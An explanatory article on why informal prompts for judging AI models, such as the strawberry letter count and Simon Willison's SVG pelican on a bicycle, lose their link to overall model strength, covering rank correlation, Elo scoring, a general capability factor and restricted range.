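# Why informal capability probes stop tracking model strength as AI systems improve

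## What is an informal capability probe, and what would it mean for one to track model strength?

An informal capability probe is a prompt that someone gives an AI model, usually a new one, to quickly gauge how good it is. The models are mostly large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The person picks the prompt for convenience or amusement, runs it a few times at most, and judges the answer by eye. The best-known example asks how many times the letter r occurs in the word "strawberry". It spread through social media and tech forums around the middle of 2024, according to Cambridge Mathematics' *Can AI really do maths or is it just guessing cleverly*, and people were still using it in 2026.

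Kobe Yank-Jacobs (2026) recalls in *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* that most 2024 models miscounted letters about half the time. The usual explanation is that software first turns text into numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. The language model receives these numbers instead of letters, and they do not show how the words are spelled.

On 28 April 2026, the official ChatGPT account on X announced that ChatGPT could now count the r's in "strawberry". Users replied by asking about "cranberry", which also has three, and one posted a screenshot in which ChatGPT found only one. TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass* (2026) tested both words on GPT-5.5, which correctly counted three r's in "strawberry" but only two in "cranberry". The article raised the suspicion of a fix for one particular word and asked whether models were getting smarter at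 all or only better at the tests people keep giving them. People commonly take a pass on such a test as progress and a failure as a sign that the progress was not real, though a single word is little evidence for either.

### Why people test models this way

New models arrive faster than most people can assess them. In *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, Simon Willison (2026) counts five changes of "best" model among Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in November 2025 alone, and says that which model was best depended mostly on vibes. Thorough testing is also expensive. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports that running the ten evaluations in one widely cited index on that model cost $9,940. Asking a model how many r's are in "strawberry" costs almost nothing.

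People also use informal probes because they distrust published scores. In One Useful Thing's *Giving your AI a Job Interview*, Ethan Mollick complains that many tests and their answer keys are public, so models may absorb them in training, and that it is often unclear what the tests measure. He cites a question from a popular test about the title of a 1979 live album by the band Cheap Trick. In *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke is fairly confident that no big AI company releases a model without some set of scores on which it beats its competitors. If every new model comes with strong scores, those scores are little help in judging whether it is better. Goedecke instead trusts giving a model his own work, but this takes weeks or months because he has to do the work himself to know whether the model did it well.

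Probes are also easy to share. *Recreating Minecraft is Not a Benchmark* (kuber.studio, 2026) reports that the same five demonstrations were all over its author's feed within an hour of the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. They included a one-prompt copy of Minecraft, a ball bouncing in a rotating box and a pelican riding a bicycle. People can see an improvement, such as a bicycle that now has pedals, without reading a research paper.

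### Benchmarks, items, constructs and strength

Researchers use benchmarks to compare models. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a set rule for scoring them. Benchmarks often have hundreds of items or more, while an informal probe usually has one, and the person who typed it judges the answer by opinion alone.

A construct is the ability or trait that a test is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes it as a quantity that nobody can measure directly, unlike a person's height. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers needed ways to check tests of traits such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) lists several such checks, including two that matter for probes. A test has face validity if it looks, at first sight, like a test of the right thing. It has convergent validity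 if its results correlate with those of other tests of the same thing. Probes tend to have strong face validity, at least to the people who post them, but few people test whether they have convergent validity.

Model strength is how well a model does across many kinds of task, which is usually what people mean when they call one model "better" than another. No single test captures it, so researchers estimate it from many benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI combines 41 of them into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch estimates the benchmarks' relative difficulty from models tested on more than one of them, and a model scores higher by doing well on the harder ones. GPT-5.5, the model that miscounted "cranberry", scores 159, above its main rivals that spring, Claude Opus 4.7 (156) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (155). Either the index misses something important about GPT-5.5 or the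 cranberry question is a poor guide to strength.

### Skill, fit and strength

A person who runs a probe may want to know any of three things. The first is whether the model can do the specific task in the probe, such as counting letters. The probe is a good test of that if the person runs it enough times to allow for luck.

Another is fit, meaning whether the model suits the person's own work. Fit depends on the user as much as on the model. *30 Creators Tested What Claude Opus 5.5 Can Do* (Karo, MacLellan and colleagues, 2026) collected ratings from 21 writers who gave the same model the same vague request for a video, changing only the name and address of their publication. The ratings ran from 0 to 10, with a median of 6. Some of that spread is chance, since a model produces something different every time, and some writers had saved instructions that others lacked. Still, nobody could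 judge the strength of Claude Opus 5.5 from any one of those ratings.

The last question is whether one model is stronger overall than another. Strong models tend to be good at most tasks and please most users, so the three questions often have the same answer and are easy to confuse. But the answers can differ. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did poorly on many benchmarks "but people loved it", as Angelopoulos of the model-voting site LMArena put it in IBM's *AI's new benchmark rule*. Willison reports that most practitioners regarded Claude Opus 4.5 as the best model for a couple of months after November 2025, yet Epoch AI scores it at 150 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from the same month, at 153. The margins of error overlap, so the scores are weak evidence of a gap in strength. The mismatch is better evidence that practitioners were judging something other than overall strength, most likely how well the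 model wrote code for them.

### What happens when users set the test

The most careful study of informal testing so far is *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026), which calls the practice "vibe-testing". It began with a survey of 51 volunteers, nearly all of them technical people and nearly all daily users of AI. 82% said they had vibe-tested a model. Asked whether a model had ever felt significantly better or worse than its scores suggested, 86% of those who answered said yes. This is weak evidence against benchmarks, since one such experience was enough for a yes. Half of those who rated how well their impressions matched published scores gave the match five or six out of seven.

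Among respondents, 74% tested models on tasks from their own work and 65% compared the outputs of different models. Only 18% had a "golden prompt", one specific test they always use. The famous probes are therefore a small and rather unusual part of vibe-testing, in which people mostly check whether a model suits their needs.

The researchers also gathered 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites, choosing them for variety and concrete detail rather than to be representative. After labelling these with help from two AI models, they concluded that users personalize both what they ask and how they judge the answer.

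To see how much this matters, they ran an experiment on short programming problems from existing benchmarks. They wrote descriptions of four imaginary users, from a beginner who wants clear explanations to an advanced developer who wants concise code. Each problem had three versions: the original, a neutral rewording, and one that an AI model had rewritten to suit the user. Two models answered, and a small panel of AI models, which could include the two being compared, judged the answers. If only one answer was correct, it won. Otherwise the judges compared the answers on qualities such as clarity and fit with the user's workflow, weighted by what that user cared about.

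One pair was OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B. There is little doubt that GPT-5.1 is stronger, since Epoch AI scores it at 150 and the larger GPT-OSS model at 141. The table shows the share of comparisons GPT-5.1 won on 100 problems from one of the benchmarks.

| Imaginary user | Original prompt | Neutral rewording | Personalised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 3% | 6% | 77% |
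| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

On the original prompts, the stronger model, GPT-5.1, lost almost every comparison for the beginner and won almost every one for the advanced developer. Both models solved about 94% of the problems, so the preferences depended mostly on style. GPT-5.1 tended to give short, direct answers, while GPT-OSS-20B wrote at length, like a tutor. When the prompt asked for explanations, GPT-5.1 supplied them and the beginner's preference flipped. The neutral rewording changed very little, so rewording alone did not cause the flip.

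There is reason to doubt the flip, because two of the three judges were the models being compared. When the researchers left those two out, the beginner's figure on personalised prompts barely moved (72%), but the advanced developer's fell from 58% to 40%, which reverses the winner. They also had six graduate students judge a sample of 32 comparisons from two other pairs of models. On the original prompts, the students agreed with the AI judges 89% of the time, but this figure is inflated because the researchers had kept only comparisons on which at least two AI judges agreed. On the personalised prompts, agreement fell to 50%, and the students agreed with each other only 40% of the time. Itzhak and colleagues call the human results on personalised prompts inconclusive.

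The original prompts are enough to separate fit from strength, though. The students checked GPT-5.1 against the older GPT-4o, which is some 20 points weaker on Epoch's index, among other pairs. On the same problems in the same words, GPT-5.1 won 9% of comparisons for the beginner and 88% for the advanced developer. Only the user changed between those comparisons. A beginner who reported that GPT-4o was the better model would have correctly identified which model suited them but been wrong about which was stronger.

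### Tracking

A probe tracks strength when ranking models by the probe gives nearly the same order as ranking them by strength. The usual measure of "nearly" is a rank correlation, and the most common version is Spearman's ρ (rho). For n models without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. A value of 1 means identical orders, −1 means exactly reversed orders, and 0 means no relation. Using ranks removes the dependence on raw scores, as *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) points out, and this suits probes well, since nobody can say how many index points a nicer drawing is worth.

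This example uses five real models, with their scores on Epoch's index, and two invented probes, A and B. In each probe, every model makes a drawing, and someone ranks the drawings from best to worst.

| Model | Index score | Rank by strength | Rank by probe A | Rank by probe B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 161 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 154 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 146 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
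| GPT-4.1 | 138 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 129 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Probe A swaps two models that are adjacent in the strength ranking. The squared rank differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, and A tracks strength well. For probe B they add up to 20, which gives ρ = 0. Similarly, among the ten possible pairs of models, A ranks the stronger one higher in nine and B in five, the number expected by chance. A single run of the strawberry question could not produce either column, because a question with one right answer only sorts models into those that pass and those that fail.

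Published rankings give some idea of what counts as a high correlation. *RehearsalBench* (2026), a test of how well models predict the effects of changes in companies, ranked 12 models in almost the same order as their forecasts of real changes did (ρ = 0.92). Its ranking identified the better forecaster in 89% of pairs, compared with 60% for LMArena's leaderboard, which is based on user votes. Rankings on established benchmarks can also shift. When *SWE-ABS* (2026) applied stricter checks to SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, the old and new rankings of 30 AI agents correlated at only 0.79, which is a good reason to estimate strength from many benchmarks rather than one.

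A high correlation over a handful of models is also easier to get by luck than it looks. Five models can be ranked in 120 ways, and five of those rankings have a ρ of 0.9 or more with any given ranking. A probe that ranked models at random would therefore do as well as probe A one time in 24. Far more than 24 people have a favourite prompt, so some of those prompts would probably do this well by chance.

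## How did the pelican drawing test follow model quality, and when did it stop?

The pelican riding a bicycle has the best public record of any informal probe, because the software developer Simon Willison has posted the results on his blog since October 2024. His prompt is "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". Willison (2024) chose it, according to *Pelicans on a bicycle*, because he likes pelicans and was pretty sure no such files existed yet for models to have learned from. He started with 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and later called the first pelicans junk. One Claude 3.5 Sonnet drawing from that batch showed the bicycle as two circles joined by a triangle and the pelican as a grey oval with a beak like a banana.

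### What the task demands

SVG is an image format that describes shapes and their coordinates in text, so a language model that cannot produce pictures can still draw by writing code. Willison (2025), in *154 posts tagged “pelican-riding-a-bicycle”*, printed part of a drawing by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The canvas is 800 units wide and 500 high. The bicycle's wheels are circles of radius 70 with their centres 300 units apart. The pelican's neck is a curve that ends at the centre of the circle that forms its head. The model must make these numbers agree without seeing the picture, and one wrong number can leave the head detached from the neck.

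A pelican on a bicycle is also hard to draw. In a June 2025 talk, *2025 in LLMs so far, illustrated by Pelicans on Bicycles*, Willison (2025) told his audience that most of them would fail to draw a bicycle because people can't quite remember how the frame's triangles fit together. Pelicans are hard to draw too, and they are the wrong shape for cycling, so a model has to invent a pose. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dealt with this by putting a second bicycle on top of the first.

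### The June 2025 ranking

For the talk, Willison wanted to know which pelican was best, but he had 34 drawings by then and did not want to compare them all himself. With Claude's help, he wrote a small tool that put two drawings side by side. GPT-4.1 mini, a cheap OpenAI model, then picked the better illustration of a pelican riding a bicycle and gave a reason. It judged 560 of the 561 possible pairs for 18 cents.

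Willison turned the results into Elo scores, which chess organisations use to rate players. Everyone starts with the same score. Before a match between A and B, their scores R imply a probability that A will win:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

After the match, A's score changes according to how far the result differed from that expectation:

$$R_A' = R_A + K(S_A - E_A)$$

Here S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how much a single match can change a score. Suppose K is 32, a common choice in chess. If A and B have equal scores, the winner gains 16 points. If A is 200 points ahead, A should win 76% of the time, so A gains only 8 points for a win and loses 24 for a loss.

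Elo scores give more weight to recent matches, which suits chess players because their skill changes from year to year, but a drawing doesn't change. Nearly every drawing was compared with every other, so counting wins would have given much the same ranking, and the order of the matches wouldn't have affected it.

GPT-4.1 mini favoured the drawings by Google's Gemini Pro models, and Willison thought its judgment was pretty good. Gemini 2.5 Pro also did well on other measures of model strength. In April 2025 it led LMArena's leaderboard with 1439 points, 32 ahead of the next model. In July, Artificial Analysis, which combines test results into an Intelligence Index, scored it at 70, level with OpenAI's o3. In the comparison Willison (2025) quoted, only xAI's new Grok 4 scored higher, with 73.

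Price was a worse guide than either. A pelican from OpenAI's o1-pro cost Willison 88 cents, and he considered it a bit crap, while a much better one from Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about 4.5 cents.

Each entry in the ranking was a single drawing, so the 560 comparisons were good evidence about which drawing was best but much poorer evidence about which model usually draws best, and more comparisons would not have fixed this. The same model can produce very different pelicans. When Willison ran Gemini 2.5 Flash three times that April, changing only how much reasoning it could write out before answering, he got a recognisable grey pelican with a pink pouch, a plain yellow bird, and a grey bird with a flat beak. The flat-beaked bird came from the run with the highest reasoning limit, and Willison remarked that the model had over-thought it. Gemini 2.5 Flash could place quite differently on a leaderboard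 depending on which of these drawings was entered.

The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, was also a possible source of error. Language models that compare two answers sometimes choose one because of its position, and each pair of drawings was compared only once, without a second match in which their positions were swapped. But the judge's training data ended in May 2024, before most of the competing models came out, so their reputations could hardly have influenced its choices.

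Willison usually judges the pelicans himself, knowing which model drew each one. Someone who expects a good drawing from a leading model is more likely to see one, so he may somewhat overestimate how closely the pelicans followed model quality. But the drawings have improved far too much since October 2024 for his expectations to explain the change. By February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro was producing illustrations that he thought people could use.

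Willison compared five leading models from autumn 2025 and thought Gemini 3 drew the best pelican, while most practitioners preferred Claude Opus 4.5. This is a poor example of the test failing, because Gemini 3 Pro is also slightly ahead of Opus 4.5 on Epoch AI's index.

### The reversal of April 2026

On 16 April 2026, Alibaba released Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7. Willison ran a compressed 20.9 GB version of the Qwen model on his laptop. Opus 4.7, a commercial model that runs on Anthropic's servers, was among the strongest models on Epoch's index that spring.

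Willison (2026) reported in *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on my laptop drew me a better pelican* that Qwen drew a better pelican than Opus. Qwen's bicycle frame was the correct shape, while Opus's was entirely wrong. He gave Opus another try at its maximum thinking level, and it got the frame wrong in a different way.

Many people suspect AI companies of training their models to draw pelicans on bicycles. Willison did not think Alibaba had done so, but the result made him a little suspicious. He used up one of his secret prompts, a flamingo riding a unicycle, and again preferred Qwen's drawing. He very much doubted that the 21 GB Qwen model was more powerful or useful than Opus 4.7, and concluded that "even that loose connection to utility has been broken". A month later he told a Python conference that the test had "firmly exceeded its limits as a useful benchmark".

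The flamingo is weaker evidence than the pelican because Willison judged it differently. He had judged the pelicans mostly on whether the bicycle was right, but he chose Qwen's flamingo partly because of a comment in the code about its sunglasses. It also had a bow tie and what looked like a cigarette, though the wheel spokes were too long. He called the Opus flamingo competent but slightly dull. Someone who judged the flamingos as he had judged the pelicans might well have picked Opus, and each model would then have won once.

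Luck could also explain some of the result. If the two models were equally good at these drawings, Qwen would win both prompts a quarter of the time. If Opus were better and won 70% of such contests, Qwen would still win both 9% of the time. Willison has compared many drawings since 2024, and even a probe that tracks strength well will sometimes rank a weaker model first. In the invented example with ρ = 0.9, one pair in ten was in the wrong order. The April result is more striking than an ordinary upset because the models were so far apart. Bias is a poor explanation, since Willison clearly expected Opus to be the better model and still preferred Qwen's drawings both times.

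Qwen may simply have been better than Opus at drawing cartoons in SVG. Willison himself says that anyone who needed a pelican on a bicycle that day was better off with Qwen, which he ran on his laptop. If that is the explanation, the test still measured skill at drawing with code, but that skill was no longer a good guide to a model's other abilities.

Some of Willison's other results support this. When he asked for a North Virginia opossum on an e-scooter, GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, produced an animated picture far better than those from the other models he tried. That does not show that GLM-5.1 was the strongest model in the world. Companies can also work directly on improving their models' drawing. In *242 posts tagged “llm-release”*, Willison (2026) says Google is the only lab he knows of where staff have put effort into SVG specifically, and its Gemini models have a record of drawing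 excellent pelicans.

One way to separate luck from skill would be to run both models many times on a range of animals and vehicles, and have people judge the drawings without knowing which model made them. Tom Gally had already tried something closer to this in November 2025. Inspired by the pelican test, he ran 30 prompts for different SVG drawings on nine leading models (Willison, 2025). With 30 prompts, a single lucky drawing matters much less, but the test still measures only drawing.

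### What the pelicans could still detect

The connection with strength had weakened by late 2026, but it had not disappeared. Mistral Large 3, released by the French company Mistral in December 2025, drew what Willison called a terrible pelican and scored 9 on Artificial Analysis's index. The preview of its successor, Mistral Large 4, drew a good one in October 2026 and scored 38. (The company has changed the tests behind its index over time, so these scores are not comparable with the 2025 ones above.)

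Smaller differences are harder to see. In November, Meta released a cheap model called Muse Ember. Willison found its pelicans comparable to those of Muse Wonder, which costs 40 times as much. Yet *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) gives Muse Wonder a score of 44, compared with Ember's 36. Willison had Ember draw a pelican at each of its six effort levels, which control how much reasoning the model does. One attempt failed to produce a complete file, and more effort did not reliably produce a better picture. Someone who tried only one level could therefore have got a good pelican, a worse one or none.

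Claude Fable 5.2 had a more serious failure in the same week. At its highest effort level it returned no image, because it had used up its 128,000 tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, on thinking. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, two other Anthropic models, had failed in the same way. At the next effort level down, Fable drew a good pelican, with a leg on each side of the bicycle. If Willison had tested only the highest level, Fable would have come last, even though it ranked first on Artificial Analysis's index.

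Three models in Google's Gemini 4 family, Carbon, Neon and Hydrogen, allow a more direct comparison. Willison (2026), in *163 posts tagged “pelican-riding-a-bicycle”*, put their drawings in a grid, at low, medium and high effort. He judged Carbon's pelicans the best, followed by Neon's and then Hydrogen's. Carbon drew a pelican in a sailor cap at the seaside, with a fish in the bicycle's basket, while Hydrogen drew a plain bird on a plain bicycle. A slide from Google gave their scores on Artificial Analysis's index as 61 for Neon, 60 for Carbon and 54 for Hydrogen.

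The drawings rank Hydrogen last, as the index does, but reverse the order of the other two models, which are only a point apart. The rank correlation is 0.5, which is weak evidence of agreement because, with only three models, a random ranking would score at least that high half the time.

Willison then noticed that he had missed an extra-high effort level, which Neon and Hydrogen have but Carbon lacks. At this level, Hydrogen's pelican was competitive with Neon's. The table shows how many tokens each model wrote for each drawing.

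| Effort | Carbon | Neon | Hydrogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9,153 | 4,974 | 2,996 |
| Medium | 11,020 | 7,846 | 3,964 |
| High | 20,305 | 9,691 | 5,311 |
| Extra high | not available | 26,546 | 31,477 |

At the three shared effort levels, Carbon wrote between 2.8 and 3.8 times as many tokens as Hydrogen, so Willison was partly comparing how much the models wrote. When Hydrogen wrote six times as much as before, most of its disadvantage went away, and its cost rose from 4 cents to 24. Length does not explain the whole difference, since Carbon at low effort wrote slightly less than Neon at high effort and still produced a more detailed scene. But the amount of writing at "high" effort evidently varies between models, and a ranking at one level may not hold at another.

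Taken together, the 2026 results look like this:

| Stronger model | Weaker model | Index scores | Better pelican |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral Large 3 | 38 and 9 | Mistral Large 4 |
| Muse Wonder | Muse Ember | 44 and 36 | About equal |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 61 and 54 | Neon, but close at extra-high effort |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Gemini 4 Carbon | 61 and 60 | Carbon |

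The stronger model drew a clearly better pelican only where the gap between models was very large. Four pairs are too few to establish how large the gap has to be, especially with one drawing per setting and one person judging most of them. The April result is an awkward exception, because Opus 4.7 and a model that fits on a laptop should have been far enough apart for the test to rank them correctly.

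Some new models still had not mastered the task. GLM-5.4, which Willison tested on 23 November 2026, drew a recognisable pelican on a bicycle that did not look as if it could steer. A bad pelican could still point to a weakness in a model, at least in drawing, even though a good one was by then little evidence that the model was better than its main competitors.

### A harder prompt

By November 2026, Willison had added another test, in which he asks a model to use real map data to make a 3D animation of Yonkers, a city just north of New York, standing up as a giant robot and stomping around Manhattan, Queens and Brooklyn. He first tried it on Claude Fable 5.2. He used it on Gemini 4 Carbon the next day because Gemini's pelicans had "all been great for a while now", which left little room for a better model to stand out.

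The new prompt separated models that the pelican test had not. Willison was happy with both the bicycle and the bird in the pelican drawing from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. But neither Astra nor the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol turned Yonkers into a robot as well as Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon had.

It is unclear whether this difference reflects model strength. Willison noted that Astra was scoring slightly below Fable 5.2 on various benchmarks, which fits the animations. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) found the two roughly tied on Epoch's index, which fits them less well. Willison also ran the OpenAI models in OpenAI's coding program and Carbon in Google's. Such programs give a model tools and manage its work over many steps, so a better animation may be partly due to the program. With only one animation from each model, luck also matters, as it did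 with the pelicans.

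## Why would an odd test agree with general ability in the first place?

Models that drew good pelicans in code in 2025 also tended to be good at answering chemistry questions and fixing software, though drawing a pelican has little obvious connection with either. The most likely reason is that AI models that do well on one kind of task usually do well on most others.

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed the same pattern in people. Those who scored well on one mental test tended to score well on very different ones, and he proposed that a single quantity, g, explained this. A general factor like g assigns each test-taker one value, and these values account for much of the variation in scores across many tests. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that such a factor may be only a statistical regularity. Finding one does not prove that a single ability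 causes the pattern, in people or in AI models.

### Scores that rise together

Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks, which it sorted into maths, coding, reasoning and other. For each pair of benchmarks, it calculated the rank correlation across the models with scores on both. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Models' ranking on a coding benchmark therefore predicts their ranking on a maths benchmark almost as well as it predicts their ranking on another coding benchmark.

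Some of these pairs may have had as few as five models in common, so chance could partly explain their agreement, but larger data sets show much the same pattern. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 model configurations (each a model at one effort setting), all scored on the same 12 benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, at 0.79 on average. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. Both papers used scores from Artificial Analysis, so they don't independently confirm each other.

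Epoch AI also ran a principal component analysis in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, then another sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. The largest component captured about half of the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so a model gets a high value by doing well on nearly all the benchmarks.

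The next component was much smaller, and only just larger than random data would produce. It had positive weights for benchmarks of long tasks and computer use, and negative weights for video, vision and very hard maths. Epoch called it "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all Claude models, while the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. Most models had scores on only some of the benchmarks, so Epoch filled the gaps with estimates from similar models, which may make the scores look more uniform than they are.

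Even a simple probe can pick up a factor as broad as general ability. Its result depends partly on general ability, partly on skills specific to the task and partly on luck. If the models differ enormously in general ability, those differences will outweigh the other two influences, even when the task is silly. The pelican drawing requires several skills at once, and stronger models tend to be better at all of them.

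The task has to be hard enough that some models do badly and easy enough that some do well, since a test that every model passes or every model fails cannot rank them. Within those limits, almost any task will correlate with the others, though the strength of the correlation varies widely. Epoch AI found that its index had a median correlation of 0.90 with the individual benchmarks. The lowest was 0.46, even though the index uses all of these benchmarks as inputs.

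### Why developers' choices might matter

Epoch describes two possible reasons for the large general component. In what it calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each has to be improved separately, but the scores still rise together because customers want all of the abilities and developers work on them all. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds.

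Odd tests are a better way to tell the deep explanation from the contingent one. Hardly any customers want a pelican on a bicycle, so if the contingent explanation were right, models would have no particular reason to get better at drawing one. Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark that models have not seen in training and checking whether it correlates with general capability. The early pelican drawings came fairly close to being such a test, and their steady improvement slightly favours the deep explanation. The evidence is weak because drawing in SVG also relies on ordinary coding skill, which developers were certainly working on, and because people are more likely to remember the odd tests that seemed to work.

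Epoch takes Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced maths. If that explanation is right, an odd test agrees with general ability only as long as developers keep improving the skills it happens to need.

### Old models and new ones

Much of the agreement between tests also comes from which models people compare. A model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 at nearly everything, so two tests that include both will almost always rank them in the same order. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's time horizons, which estimate the length of the tasks a model can complete and cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). The reading benchmark Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can more easily differ from those of other tests.

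Krakauer and Zhu both tried to remove this effect by estimating how much of each score a model's release date would predict, then analysing what was left. For Krakauer's 19 models and five benchmarks, the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the general component's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's data, the general factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the margin of error includes no fall at all. Model size has a similar effect. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* concluded that the dominant factor in an earlier leaderboard was largely a stand-in for size.

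So the agreement weakens but does not disappear. A model that is unusually good for its age on one benchmark tends to be unusually good on others. Zhu notes that these adjustments may remove too much, because part of what release date predicts is real improvement in newer models.

Whether a probe ranks models correctly depends on how far apart they are in strength, and models from the same year can be very far apart. GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B Chat both came out in 2023. Krakauer's scale of general ability runs from 0 for the weakest model in the analysis to 100 for the strongest. GPT-4 scores 58 and Llama 2 scores 0, so nearly any sensible test would put them in the right order.

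### Restricted range

Restricted range is a narrow spread of ability among those compared, which lowers a correlation even if the test is unchanged. Universities face this problem when they check their entrance exams, because they have grades only for the students they admitted. Most of those students did well in the exam, so their scores predict grades less well than scores would among all applicants. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* recounts that the psychologist Cyril Burt called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an exam by how well it ranks the people already selected.

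The usual correction is a formula by another psychologist, Thorndike, which Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, set out. It starts with the correlation among the people selected and estimates the correlation among everyone. Turned round, it gives the correlation to expect when the spread narrows:

$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

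Here r is the correlation in the wide group, r′ is the correlation in the narrow group, and u is the standard deviation of strength in the narrow group divided by that in the wide group.

Suppose a probe correlates with strength at 0.9 across all models. Strength then accounts for 0.81 of the variation in probe results, the square of the correlation. The other 0.19 comes from luck, the judge and skills peculiar to the probe. If the comparison includes only models with a quarter of the original spread in strength, the correlation falls even though the probe is just as good as before. Variance depends on the square of the spread, so the part due to strength shrinks to a sixteenth, or about 0.05, while the rest stays at 0.19. Strength now accounts for only 21% of the variation, and the correlation is the square root of that, about 0.46.

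The table shows the result for other spreads. The last column is the share of pairs in which the probe would rank the stronger model higher, if strength and probe results both followed bell curves.

| Spread of strength | Correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 0.90 | 86% |
| Half | 0.72 | 76% |
| A quarter | 0.46 | 65% |
| A tenth | 0.20 | 56% |

Guessing would get 50% of pairs right, so in the bottom row an excellent probe is barely better than a coin.

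The spread can shrink to less than a quarter. The five models in the earlier example of tracking, from GPT-4o to Claude Fable 5, have a standard deviation of about 12.7 points on Epoch's index. For GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the leading models of spring 2026, it is about 2.1 points, or a sixth as much. If a probe had a correlation of 0.9 with the index in the wider group, the formula would predict about 0.32 in the narrower one. The probe would probably be little help to someone choosing between those three.

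Widening the spread of ability among the models tested strengthens the correlation, which *Direct Selection* calls range enhancement. Someone who tries a favourite prompt on every model since 2022 will probably find a strong correlation with general ability. That correlation is a poor guide to how well the prompt will rank this month's releases, which is usually what people want to know.

Established benchmarks have the same problem. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, compared 34 models and found a correlation of 0.72 between their scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. But the five best models at coding were within 1.3 points of each other on the coding test and spread over 9.1 points on the science test, so knowing which was best at coding would have helped little in predicting their order in science.

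### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes that probe results rise linearly with strength and scatter equally at every level. Neither assumption holds once nearly every model draws a good pelican, because stronger models then no longer produce visibly better drawings. The formula also assumes that models are selected for the narrow group by strength itself, but people usually choose models because they are new or popular. This is indirect restriction, which needs a different formula.

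It is also meant for ordinary correlations between scores, so it only roughly predicts the change in a rank correlation. Pass-or-fail questions, such as the strawberry question, are another problem. Pfaffel and colleagues simulated selection with pass-or-fail outcomes and got more accurate estimates by filling in the missing outcomes statistically than by using Thorndike's formulas. The figure of 0.46 therefore illustrates how large the effect can be, and the true figure for a particular probe could be quite different.

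Restricted range also can't explain every change in a narrower group. According to the formula, it can shrink a positive correlation towards zero but can't make it negative. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, found a correlation that did turn negative, between a maths benchmark, MATH, and a reasoning benchmark, MuSR, on a public leaderboard of 4,576 models. The correlation was about 0.5 across all the models, but −0.64 in a subset of 188 that over-represented well-known models and −0.68 among 111 mid-sized models. In both groups, models that did better on one benchmark tended to do worse on the other.

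Differences in size explain much of the contrast between the subset and the whole leaderboard, but not the negative correlation within the subset, which barely changed when Sha and Zhao controlled for size. They suspect that this correlation comes from how models got into the subset or how developers trained them. If developers of similar models emphasise different things in training, a probe could consistently misrank those models, and more runs would not correct the ranking.

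### Is strength one quantity?

All of this treats strength as a single quantity, which several researchers doubt. Krakauer argues that the general factor in AI models has already peaked. It accounted for 92% of the variation on five benchmarks among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among models from the following six months. Krakauer attributes the drop to companies starting to specialise after they had all been building larger versions of much the same thing.

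This is suggestive at best, because each period had only seven models with complete scores. A narrower spread of strength among the later seven could also have lowered the figure, even without specialisation. Krakauer tested for factors beyond the general one and found none larger than chance would produce.

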